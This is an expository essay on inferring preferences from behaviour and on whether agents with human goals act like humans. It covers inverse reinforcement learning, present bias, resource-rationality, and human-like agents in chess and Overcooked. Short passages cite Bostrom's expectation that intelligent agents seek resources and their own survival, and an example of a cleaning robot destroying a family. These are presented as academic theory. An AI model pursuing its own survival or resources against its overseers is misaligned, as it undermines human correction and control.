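# Whether agents with human-like goals must act like humans, and how preferences are inferred from behaviour

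## Goals, behaviour and what connects them

People explain each other's behaviour by pointing to goals, and they guess each other's goals from behaviour. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and machine learning researchers have turned these habits into two formal questions. The first is whether an intelligent agent with a person's goals, in that person's situation, would do what the person does. The second is what an observer can learn about a person's preferences from their behaviour, given that people forget things, believe false things, lose patience and plan only so far ahead.

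A woman leaves her office to get coffee, walks past a café on the first corner, and goes into another one three blocks further on. She may prefer the far café, or she may never have noticed the near one, which is upstairs behind a small sign. Or she may have gone to the far one every day for years and no longer think about it. Someone watching from across the street would see the same walk in each case.

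People come up with rival explanations like these on their own. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) showed 31 people a map on which someone ended up at the slightly farther of two doughnut shops, and asked them to explain the route. One answer was that he might enjoy that shop more, another that he "did not know there was a closer location", and a third that he had set out for a vegetarian café and given in to temptation on the way.

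### The parts of the problem

The environment is everything in the case that doesn't depend on what the woman wants or how she thinks. It consists of the possible states (which corner she is on, whether the café there is open), the actions she can take (walk on, go in) and how those actions change the state. Formal work usually treats it as a Markov decision process, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action.

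A reward function assigns each action in each state a number that measures how much the agent values it. Suppose the agent values going into the near café at 6, going into the far one at 10, and walking at 0.

A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, or the probability of each action. For example, "on the first corner, walk on" is one rule in a policy. The full policy also covers corners the agent never visits, which is one reason an observer rarely sees all of it.

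Rewards arrive at different times, so comparing them takes a common measure. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay (economists often write it β). A reward of 10 that is three steps away counts for 10 × γ³ now. The value of a policy from some state s is the sum of the rewards it can be expected to bring from there on, each discounted for its delay:

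V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and E means the average over whatever chance may bring. A single action has a value too. It is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads, assuming the agent does as well as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability P. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) presents both formulas as the common starting point of economists and machine learning researchers who infer preferences.

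In the café case, the value of each action can be calculated by working backwards from the far café. With γ = 0.9, going in at the door is worth 10. Walking on is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 one corner earlier, 8.1 a corner before that, and 7.29 at the first corner. The near café is worth 6, so an agent who always takes the most valuable action walks on. If γ is 0.8, walking on from the first corner is worth only 5.12, and the same agent stops at the near café. The choice switches at a γ of about 0.84. A change in the environment can also switch it. If γ is 0.9 but the far café has a one in four chance of being closed, with no time to turn back, walking on is worth 0.75 × 7.29, or about 5.47, and the agent stops at the near café.

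Her tastes did not change. She also made no mistake at γ = 0.8, because a constant discount factor helps determine which plan is best. Rawat and Rust therefore list the discount factor with the reward function as part of the decision problem.

So far the woman has calculated correctly, but people often make mistakes. Such mistakes come from the planner, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all of the agent's biases and limits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write it as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. A perfect planner always picks the action with the highest value. A noisily rational one picks better actions more often but doesn't always pick the best. Other planners describe agents that start from false beliefs, repeat yesterday's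 route, or show some other form of bounded rationality, which means making decisions with limited information, time, memory or computation.

Armstrong and Mindermann hold the environment fixed. With the environment written in, the relation is:

reward function + planner + environment → policy

The three stories about the coffee walk now differ in specific ways, although in each one she walks past the near café and γ is 0.9.

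| Story | Near café | Far café | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 6 | 10 | Compares the two correctly |
| Ignorance | 10 | 6 | Plans well, but leaves out the near café |
| Habit | 10 | 6 | Repeats yesterday's route |

The first question is what policy follows from a given reward function and environment. It has no answer until the planner is also specified. Under the second or third row of the table, a machine with the woman's tastes, a perfect planner and a full map of the street would go into the near café.

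The second question runs in the opposite direction, from the policy and the environment to the reward function. This is harder because the planner is hidden too, so the observer must infer both the planner and the reward function from the same behaviour. In an essay on how such inferences can go wrong, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that people know all the relevant facts can't conclude that this person wanted a drink, and would naturally conclude that the person likes going for walks.

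### Preference, choice, welfare and reward

It is easy to slide between these four words, and a lot of bad inference comes from doing so.

"Preference" is ambiguous in ordinary speech. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, Hausman (2012) distinguishes four main concepts. To prefer something can mean to enjoy it more, to judge it better, to favour it (as when a hiring rule gives one group a better chance) or simply to choose it. The woman might enjoy the near café's coffee more and still judge the far café better all things considered, because her brother runs it. Hausman argues that economists should use "preference" to mean this all-things-considered judgement, which takes in everything the person thinks relevant. This sense is also closest to what people usually hope to infer from behaviour.

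A choice, by contrast, is something a person does. Some economists hold that a preference is just a pattern in choices and doesn't cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences calls this the behaviourist reading and contrasts it with a mentalist one, on which preferences are states of mind. The mentalists' main argument is that choices also depend on beliefs, and the coffee walk supports this. If the woman has never noticed the near café, it would be odd to say that she prefers the far one to it. Hausman's *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024) continues the dispute, defending the claim that revealed preference theory, which infers preferences from choices, is "completely untenable" against criticism from Erik Angner, Francesco Guala and Johanna Thoma. Thoma argues that economists often have good reason, given their purposes, to leave the causes of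 choice unspecified. That seems right if the purpose is to predict how much coffee each café will sell next week on an unchanged street, but wrong if it is to find out what the woman would want if she knew about the upstairs café.

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. The encyclopedia distinguishes views that tie it to material conditions, satisfied wishes, or mental states such as happiness. Only the view about wishes refers to preferences in the usual sense, and even then preference and welfare can differ, because people care about things other than themselves. Suppose the woman goes to the far café because it pays its staff properly, though the walk tires her and the coffee is worse. Her choice expresses her preference but may not make her own life better. The encyclopedia concludes that it doesn't seem possible to link preference strongly to both choice and welfare.

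A reward is a number in a model that can stand for anything the agent cares about, including brothers and wages, although the word suggests pleasure or payment. Formal work uses a reward function in place of preferences because numbers, unlike a bare ranking, can be added up over time, weighted by probability and maximised. Suppose the far café is worth 7 instead of 10. The ranking of the two cafés is the same as before, but walking on is now worth 7 × 0.729, or about 5.1, so the woman should stop at the near one, which is worth 6. The sizes of the gaps between options therefore matter, and a ranking doesn't show them. One classic method of finding them uses gambles. If she is indifferent between the near café for certain and a 60 per cent chance of the far one (with no coffee otherwise), then 6 and 10 are the right numbers on a scale where no coffee counts as 0.

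Numbers can represent even a simple ranking of a person's options only if the person can compare any two of them and never prefers A to B and B to C but C to A. Real people may violate both conditions, and some preferences can't be represented by numbers.

### Where the backward question came from

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off, so from the start the idea involved inferring welfare from choices.

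Half a century later, John Rust inferred one man's preferences from a series of decisions made over time. Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the buses of Madison, Wisconsin, and had to keep deciding which engines to replace. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) used ten years of monthly records on 104 buses. The state was the mileage since the last replacement, and the action was to replace the engine or keep it. Rust assumed that Zurcher balanced maintenance costs against unexpected breakdowns optimally, then estimated the costs that would make his decisions the best ones. Those included the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down with passengers on board, which an outsider generally can't observe. Rust called this the "inverse" of the usual problem of finding the best replacement schedule. Economists call the general approach structural estimation.

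Machine learning came to the same problem separately. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward function. They had in mind both apprenticeship learning, in which a machine picks up a skill from an expert, and scientific work to find out what reward function a natural system is optimising. Researchers have since done some of this scientific work with animals (AIhub, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, 2023). Rawat and Rust show that the economists and the computer scientists ended up with very similar equations. The economists mostly want to predict how people will respond to a new tax or rule, while the computer scientists mostly want to train machines.

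### Why not just copy the behaviour?

Imitation learning can be used to train a machine to drive like a good driver without inferring what the driver values. It fits a policy directly to records of situations and the actions people took in them, and it doesn't need to assume that the actions were good. Economists have a close equivalent in reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour without making any claim about preferences.

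A machine that copies someone's behaviour also copies their mistakes. Suppose the woman doesn't know about an alley that would halve her walk. A machine that copies her route will always take the long way, but one that has inferred which coffee she wants, and has a map, can find the alley. Abbeel and Ng (2004) hoped for this advantage in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which uses driving as an example of a task where it is hard to write down exactly how to trade one aim off against another. Rawat and Rust describe a project that applied the approach at scale, using 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the result improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

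A copied policy also gives little guidance once the environment changes. If the far café closes, "walk three blocks and go in" is useless, but a reward function that assigns a 6 to the near café can still be used to decide where to go. The same problem arises with Danish car taxes, which have long been among the highest in the world and have hardly varied, so there are almost no examples of what Danes do when the tax is low. Rawat and Rust report that Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what car buyers value and then simulated other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol made most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

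Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward function is usually a much more compact description of a task than a policy. In a city with 5,000 street corners, a policy for getting coffee needs 5,000 entries, while a reward function might need one number per café and another for the nuisance of walking a block. They also list ease of interpretation among the reward function's advantages. For example, someone could look at the short list of numbers for the coffee task and object to one of them.

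All of these benefits depend on getting the reward function right, which requires an assumption about how a person's behaviour relates to their goals. Imitation doesn't need that assumption. Suppose the woman avoids the alley because she likes the trees on the avenue. A machine that attributes her route to ignorance and sends her through the alley makes her walk worse, while one that simply copied her route would have kept her on the avenue.

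## Does having the same goals mean acting the same way?

As the coffee walk showed, agents with the same goals can behave differently, at least if "goals" means the reward function. But people who claim that an intelligent agent with human goals would act like a human may mean something else by "goals", which would make theirs a different claim.

### What "human goals" can mean

In the strictest sense, an agent has the same goals as a person only if their reward functions match in every number, including the numbers for things the person would never think to mention.

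Professed values describe much less of what an agent wants than its reward function does. Silver and colleagues proposed that a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to learn to see, remember, talk and even coax children into making less mess. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replied that the robot might instead destroy every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets and the family. Someone who says "I just want a clean kitchen" professes the same goal as the robot but destroys none of these things, because she also cares about them. This is a good reason to reject the claim that agents with the same professed values must act the same way. It isn't evidence against the same claim about reward functions, because the robot's reward function lacks nearly everything in hers.

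Or the phrase may refer to what evolution selected for, roughly, leaving descendants. Hunger and friendship tended to serve that end, but people eat and make friends for other reasons. A man whose personal goal was to have as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and hardly any men do.

If an agent's goals include acting like a human, such as forgetting what people forget and putting off what people put off, then any agent that achieves them acts like a human by definition. This version of the claim is useless, because nobody could write down such goals without already knowing how humans act. The same problem develops gradually when someone answers each counterexample by adding a term to the reward function, for example by assuming that a person who was late values lateness. With enough added terms, any behaviour counts as optimal. The claim is only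 worth testing if someone writes down the goals before looking at the behaviour.

### What else has to match

Two agents with the same reward function can act differently because they have different beliefs. Suppose two commuters are equally keen to be home by seven, but only one has heard that the bridge is shut. That commuter takes the ferry, while the other drives and gets stuck in traffic.

Agents with the same goals can also differ in their bodies and in the actions open to them. A person who wants to go on living looks both ways before crossing the road. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that software can switch bodies or make exact copies of itself, so it may have little reason to protect any particular body. An agent with a recent backup could value its survival as much as the person does and still cross without looking. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) goes further,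 arguing that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) will have such different actions and states that it typically won't share a framework with humans for agreeing on values. If that is right, it may not make sense to say that a human and such an AI have the same reward function, because a reward function assigns numbers to states and actions.

Time preference alone changed which café the woman chose. Present bias, which multiplies the value of everything that isn't immediate by an extra factor b below 1, has stranger effects, as the next example shows.

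Computing power affects how an agent acts because thinking takes time. An essay on Edge, a website for scientists and other thinkers, gives the example of a pedestrian in the path of a car. Deciding to pull the pedestrian clear is no use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. A slow thinker therefore needs a quick rule for such moments, while a fast one with the same wish to save lives has time to weigh the options.

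Learning history can affect even eye movements. *Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) describes an experiment in which people looked along a row of six four-letter strings and decided whether all of them were words. Their eyes moved on sooner from common words than from rare ones. In the paper's model, a reader who has often seen a string starts out more confident that it is a word, and needs less evidence before moving on. Two readers who are offered the same pay but have read different things should therefore move their eyes differently. Experience can also change goals. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have a child, expecting to come to love that child.

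Finally, the agents may have to choose between equally good actions. If two chess moves both win, the wish to win doesn't favour either, so Lewis and colleagues explain any habit of picking one of them by how the player searches for moves. Something similar happens when a person can't rank the options at all. Someone torn between a better-paid job and one near her sick father might take the first on Monday and the second on Thursday without any error of reasoning. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) warns that forcing people to state a preference in such cases can make a fully rational person look boundedly rational.

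### A three-day task

A man has three days to file an expense claim. Filing it is worth −6 to him on the day he does it, because it is boring and takes time. The reimbursement, which arrives some time after the deadline, is worth 14, less 0.5 for each day he delays. Any discounting comes only from present bias.

Without present bias, filing on day 1 is worth 14 − 6 = 8. Day 2 is worth 7.5 and day 3 is worth 7, so he files on day 1.

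With a present bias of b = 0.5, he counts the 6 in full on the day he files, because it is immediate, but halves everything in the future.

| Today | File now | Best alternative | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | −6 + 0.5 × 14 = 1 | File on day 2: 0.5 × (13.5 − 6) = 3.75 | Waits |
| Day 2 | −6 + 0.5 × 13.5 = 0.75 | File on day 3: 0.5 × (13 − 6) = 3.5 | Waits |
| Day 3 | −6 + 0.5 × 13 = 0.5 | Never file: 0 | Files |

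He ends up with 7 instead of 8. On day 1 he intends to file on day 2, but when day 2 comes he doesn't. Even if he could foresee on day 1 that he would wait again on day 2, he would compare 1 for filing now with 3.5 for filing on day 3, and he would still wait.

If he believes he will follow his own plans, he files on day 1 when b is above about 0.92, on day 3 when it is between about 0.46 and 0.92, and never when it is lower. Three men with identical costs and payments could therefore file promptly, at the last minute or not at all, depending on b.

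On day 1 the late filer ranks filing on day 2 above filing on day 3, but on day 2 he ranks them the other way round. No single pair of values for those two options gives both rankings. Someone who says he just has different goals, since he cares more about his comfort today, therefore has to say that his goals changed overnight, although nothing happened that he hadn't expected. That position is possible, and Lewis and colleagues allow the discounting of future rewards to count as part of what an agent values. But it means giving up the idea that the man had one set of goals for the week.

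### Intelligence and goals as separate things

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the best-known claim about how intelligence relates to goals. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which he separates from being reasonable in some richer sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. This man could be an excellent planner even if he is not reasonable in the richer sense.

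The thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom doesn't claim that giving a machine a chosen goal would be easy, and he allows exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends a narrower version that excludes goals referring to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to handle.

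In one of his arguments, he imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. A human-level agent with any goal could ask the oracle about each of its options and pick the one that serves its goal best. Together, the two would make a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis therefore has to deny that such an oracle could exist. That seems hard to defend, because any superintelligence would have to be good at predicting the results of actions.

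Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) object that an advanced agent might rewrite its own goals to bargain, promise or threaten more effectively, and that fierce competition might push many agents towards nearly the same goals. Bostrom accepts that an agent can have reasons to change its goals, including to make itself a more trustworthy partner. This objection and Armstrong's narrower thesis could both be right, since Armstrong's thesis is about which agents could exist rather than which would last. If agents rewrite their goals under competition, two agents with the same goals today could act differently next year because they face different rivals.

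None of this settles what an agent with human goals would do. Armstrong argues that if any human has ever had a goal, people who could build a human-level AI could build one with that goal. His most direct example is a digital copy of a specific person's brain. The copy might well behave like the person, but it would also have their memories, habits and impatience, so its behaviour wouldn't show that the goals were responsible.

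By allowing intelligence and goals to vary separately, the thesis indirectly implies that an agent could have a person's goals but plan much better than the person does. If the digital copy of the late filer had no present bias but faced the same costs and payments, it would file on day 1. More intelligence may also make its behaviour harder to predict. Bostrom expects very intelligent agents to seek things that help with almost any goal, such as resources and their own survival, but he doesn't think this makes their specific actions predictable.

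Human-like behaviour doesn't require human-like goals. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI could refuse to go rogue because of motives that aren't especially human.

### Would a capable agent stop making human mistakes?

According to a second argument, which goes further than orthogonality, highly capable agents will, unlike people, come close to maximising expected utility. This means assigning a value to each possible outcome of an action, weighting those values by probability, and choosing the action with the highest total.

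Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a well-known defence of this idea, opens by asking why an AI should care that expected utility is popular with academics. The usual answer is that agents who depart from expected utility can lose for certain. For example, suppose the late filer must file at an appointment and holds the one for day 3. On day 1 he would pay 0.2 to move it to day 2, since 3.75 − 0.2 is more than 3.5. On day 2 he would pay 1 to move it back, since 3.5 − 1 is more than 0.75, leaving him with his original appointment after paying 1.2 in total.

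The general argument that a capable agent with human goals would act differently from a human starts with four conditions on preferences. The agent can compare any two options (completeness), and its preferences are not circular (transitivity). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it would give up B for a gamble between A and C, provided the chance of A is high enough, though short of certainty (continuity). If it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of some third thing instead (independence). Mathematicians have proved that any agent who meets all four conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility. The argument also assumes that designers and competition will weed out agents that throw money away, so capable agents should end up close to that standard. People don't meet it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, review experiments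 by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others that found systematic violations.

Nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for someone who violates continuity. A father who won't accept even the smallest risk to his child's life for better coffee violates it. He may pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion danger to his child, but that isn't a guaranteed loss, because he gets the reduction in risk he wanted.

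An agent with exploitable preferences also loses nothing until someone exploits them. The man with the appointment loses 1.2 only if someone knows his preferences, wants his money and controls the calendar. Bostrom makes a similar point about inconsistent beliefs. A clever bookmaker could exploit them by offering a series of losing bets, but an agent that never bets has little reason to correct them. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every director is consistent, yet companies survive fierce competition. Perfect consistency also takes a great deal of computation, which an agent might better use to learn about its business.

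A further objection is that the conclusion is empty, because any behaviour fits some utility function. This is a serious problem for predicting an unknown machine, but it matters less here because the question stipulates that the agent has a person's goals. If those goals are specified in advance, expected utility maximisation predicts that the agent will file the expense claim on day 1.

So the argument gives some reason to expect capable agents to avoid the human mistakes that are common, serious and easy to correct, but it doesn't show that they will maximise expected utility in every case. Late filing may well be one of these mistakes, because the man loses 1 every time he files late, even if nobody is trading appointments.

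### Adding human limits to human goals

Perhaps people act as they do because they pursue human goals with limited human brains, and anything else with the same goals and limits would act the same way. This idea goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. In a 1955 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality*, he proposed replacing the all-knowing "economic man" with a model of behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have.

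Lewis and colleagues turn this into a precise problem. Take a machine with fixed limits, the environment it has adapted to and a measure of how good each outcome is. Among all the programs the machine can run, find the one that does best on average in that environment. A limited agent should do whatever that program does. Lieder and Griffiths call their closely related approach resource-rational analysis, and for a single decision they write the best mental shortcut h as

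h* = argmax [ E(u(result)) − E(cost) ]

The maximum is over the shortcuts a brain can carry out. The first term is the expected value of the result, and the second is the expected value lost to the time and mental effort of getting there.

Suppose the woman is looking for coffee in a strange city. If she reads every menu, she finds a coffee worth 10 but loses 3 to searching, which leaves 7. If she goes into the first place that looks decent, she gets a coffee worth 8 and loses 0.5 to searching, which leaves 7.5. She should therefore take the first decent place, a strategy that Simon called satisficing. A machine with her tastes that can read menus thirty times as fast loses only 0.1 to the full search and is left with 9.9, so it should read them all.

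On the resource-rational view, human minds come close to making the best use of their limited resources, so their goals and limits together should be enough to predict their behaviour. This is a stronger claim than saying that people have limits, because most possible limited minds would use their resources badly.

Some experiments support the idea that agents with the same goals can act differently if their minds have different limits. In one that Lewis and colleagues describe, people had to respond aloud to a tone and press a button in response to a pattern. They earned more for being fast but lost points if they pressed the button before speaking. The best gap between the two responses was therefore short, but long enough that random variation wouldn't often reverse them. Researchers worked out the best strategy under this payment scheme for two simulated minds, one that could select only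 one response at a time and one that could select several at once. The best timings differed between the two, and people's timings were closer to those of the mind that selected one response at a time.

The word-reading experiment supports the same conclusion. When the pay favoured accuracy over speed, people's eyes rested longer on each string, as the model had predicted, even though the pay depended only on the final button press. The model fitted best when it included the delays of real eyes and brains, and worst when it left them all out.

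However, people asked to judge whether more dots are moving left or right collect too much evidence before answering. They would earn more by deciding sooner, because their earnings depend on how many judgements they get right. Lieder and Griffiths themselves think it is "too early to know how resource-rational people really are".

It is also hard to say what would refute the view, because when a prediction fails, a researcher can conclude that the model had the limits wrong and try others. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) acknowledge that the assumption of optimality is "maintained (but not tested)". Lieder and Griffiths likewise allow an analysis to stop while people still deviate substantially from its predictions, if the researchers have made a reasonable attempt to model the limits accurately. Revising the limits in this way is sensible if the aim is to discover what they are, but a good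 fit after several rounds of revision is rather weak evidence that human goals and human limits are enough to produce human behaviour.

One can defend the claim that an agent with a person's reward function will act like that person, except when options are tied or neither can rank them, if it also has the same beliefs, body, available actions, treatment of time, computing power and learning history, and makes equally good use of what it has. If people make the best use of their limited resources, the agent need only do the same to meet the last condition. If they don't, it would also have to copy their particular mistakes.

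A fair test would measure people's limits on one set of tasks and then hold those estimates fixed. The two-response experiment offers a partial model for this. In the one version where participants differed enough, the researchers estimated each person's processing speeds from separate data, and these speeds explained a significant share of the differences between people. A full test would then give people a new task with clear pay, plenty of practice and feedback. If they still missed the best available strategy in the same direction, human goals and limits would not be enough to explain what they do. The dot-judging result might already be an example, unless people simply like being right. A researcher would have to measure that liking separately before using it to explain the result.

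Evidence could also show that limits matter less than the resource-rational view implies. If fast, well-informed artificial agents with human goals and no built-in present bias kept filing their expenses on day 3, the goals themselves would probably be causing the delay.

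## Comparing people with artificial agents given the same task

Games are a good source of evidence because their rules define the goal in advance. In chess, as Rawat and Rust note, the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The same rules apply to people and to programs trained without human games. If the goal were enough to determine behaviour, a program and a person of equal strength would usually choose the same move.

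### How to measure likeness

Two chess players can win equally often but blunder in different positions, so researchers compare individual moves. The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a program picks the move that a person made.

Even a perfect model of human play would score well below 100 per cent at predicting people's moves. Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of players move a knight, 35 per cent a bishop and 25 per cent a pawn. A program that has to name one move can be right at most 40 per cent of the time, and it achieves this by always choosing the knight, unlike the players, whose choices vary. Accuracy measures only the choice of move, but people also stop to think and resign lost games. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) found no earlier engine that modelled either.

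Opening a door is a continuous movement without separate moves to count, so researchers compare the whole path of an agent's hand with that of a person's. Dynamic time warping aligns the two paths by stretching or squeezing parts of them, then adds up the remaining gaps. The Wasserstein distance compares how often each position occurs and does not depend on order. For example, a person's hand might pass through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 as it opens a door. A robot hand that makes the same movement at half speed counts as identical under dynamic time warping, which does not penalize differences in timing. A robot hand that closes the door by moving from 3 to 0 through the same positions counts as identical under the Wasserstein distance.

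Raw distances are hard to interpret. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, put them on a common scale:

likeness = 1 − (agent's distance − human distance) / (random distance − human distance)

The agent's distance is how far its paths are from people's, the human distance is how far people's paths are from one another, and the random distance is how far random movements are from people's. If these are 30, 10 and 50, the agent's likeness score is 1 − (30 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.5. A score of 1 means the agent is as close to people as they are to each other. A score below 0 means it moves less like a person than random movement does.

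A cruder measure is how often people and agents reach the same situations. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, shrank video game screens to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They divided the number of distinct screens that both people and the agent reached by the number that either reached. If each reached 100 screens and 50 of those were the same, the overlap would be 50/150, or a third. This leaves out the order of the screens, how often each came up and which buttons were pressed.

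Human judges can notice oddities that no formula covers, but their verdicts depend on what they are comparing. Guo and colleagues showed 19 people pairs of videos of simulated hands at work. When the pairs mixed various agents and people, the judges picked the best agent's videos as more human-like 71 per cent of the time, almost as often as real people's videos (74 per cent). When every pair set an agent against a person, the judges mistook the same agent for the human only 39 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent or so expected if they couldn't tell the two apart.

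### Chess engines and human players

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested three families of chess program on games people played online. They used about 500,000 positions at each of nine skill levels, with ratings from 1100 to 1900 (the site's average was 1525).

| Program | Source of its skill | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Deep search, with scoring rules written by experts | 33–41% |
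| Leela | Games against itself | Up to 46% |
| Maia | Human games | Up to 52.9% |

The chess programs Stockfish and Leela are built to win. Maia has a neural network much like Leela's, but its makers trained it to predict the next human move, using 12 million human games for each skill level. Most of its advantage in predicting human moves therefore seems to come from those games. Showing Maia the previous moves also raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and stopping it from looking ahead raised it by 5 to 10, even though looking ahead makes a program play better.

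Chess sites have long weakened Stockfish for human opponents by limiting how many moves ahead it can search. A weakened Stockfish has the goal of winning and a tight limit on computation, which is roughly how resource-rational theories describe a person. Yet McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that the strongest version available predicted even fairly weak players' moves better than the shallow versions did. So giving an agent less computing power doesn't make it play like a person with less skill. A fixed search depth cuts off every line of play at about the same point, whereas a person may follow one exciting attack for six moves and overlook a simple threat elsewhere on the board.

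*Maia-2* (2024) improved on Maia by replacing its separate models with a single one that takes the players' skill as an input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced the latest version, Maia-3. On 884,049 positions from fast online games, Maia-3 matched 57.1 per cent of human moves, against 52.0 for Maia-2 and 55.9 for Allie, the program from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Monroe and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on games that Leela had played against itself. The new network made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The same design can therefore produce human-like or superhuman play, depending on whose games it is trained on.

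### Playing with other people

A strong chess move is strong against any opponent, but when players depend on each other, an agent can do extremely well with copies of itself and badly with people.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish. Each soup earns both of them 20 points, so they have the same goal. The researchers trained some agents only with other agents, in some cases with copies of themselves (self-play). They trained others with a simple model of human play, built from recordings of pairs of people playing together.

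Each of the sixty people then played in five kitchens with one type of agent. Pairs that included an agent trained with the human model scored higher in three kitchens, and about as high as the best alternative in the other two. The gap was smaller than in tests with simulated people, probably because real people learned to work around the agent's habits.

In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while their human partners filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained without human data usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Clockwise and anticlockwise work equally well if both cooks go the same way, so the goal doesn't determine which convention they adopt, just as it doesn't determine which side of the road people drive on.

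Self-play agents can differ from each other in the same way. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained several cooks with the same reward, learning method and range of kitchens but different random starting points, then put them in identical situations. When holding an onion just below a pot, some tended to move left and others up towards the pot. In the corner of the ring-shaped kitchen, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

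Zhang and colleagues used this variety to train a better partner. Their new agent practised with many of these cooks, at different stages of their training, in a wide range of generated kitchens. In a test with 73 people, pairs that included it scored higher than pairs with any of five other agents, although it had learned nothing from human play. It succeeded partly by adjusting to its partner. In one situation, it would put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but head for a different pot if its partner was a beginner, to make sure that at least one soup got made. A high score with people therefore doesn't measure how closely an agent resembles them. Carroll and colleagues measured likeness more directly, by testing how well each agent's policy predicted what people did next, and the self-play agents predicted it poorly.

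Simulated partners are a weak substitute for people in such tests. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared recordings of human players with models trained on human play, and found that the models didn't cover the full range of what people did, such as how they divided up cooking and serving. People also do things that agents haven't met in training. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that putting plates on several counters made some agents stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, although they could perform every step needed to make more soup.

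In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and need some cooperation to get far. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without any human games. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game, a single DORA among agents trained on human data did no better than average, while a single agent trained on human data lost by a wide margin among DORAs.

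An example from Carroll and colleagues helps explain why the number of players matters. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent can safely plan for a perfect opponent. It might plan on 3 points and get 7 when its human opponent makes a mistake. If the two players share their points, the same assumption is dangerous, and the agent might plan on 8 and get 1. In Diplomacy, too, a good move depends on what the other players are likely to do. DORA had learned to play well with copies of itself, and playing with people is a different environment even under the same rules and on the same board.

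One remedy is to give an agent the goal of winning but penalise it for straying too far from a policy that imitates human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes earlier work in which this method produced much stronger play than imitation alone and predicted human moves at least as well.

### Bodies, effort and human demonstrations

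Racing drivers all aim for the fastest lap. In *Comparing driving behavior of humans and autonomous driving in a professional racing simulator*, Remonda, Veas and Luzhnica (2021) trained an agent to operate the steering, throttle and brake of a simulated car. The agent matched human lap times but used the controls differently. Unlike a human driver, such a program doesn't have to move its feet between pedals or cope with tired arms.

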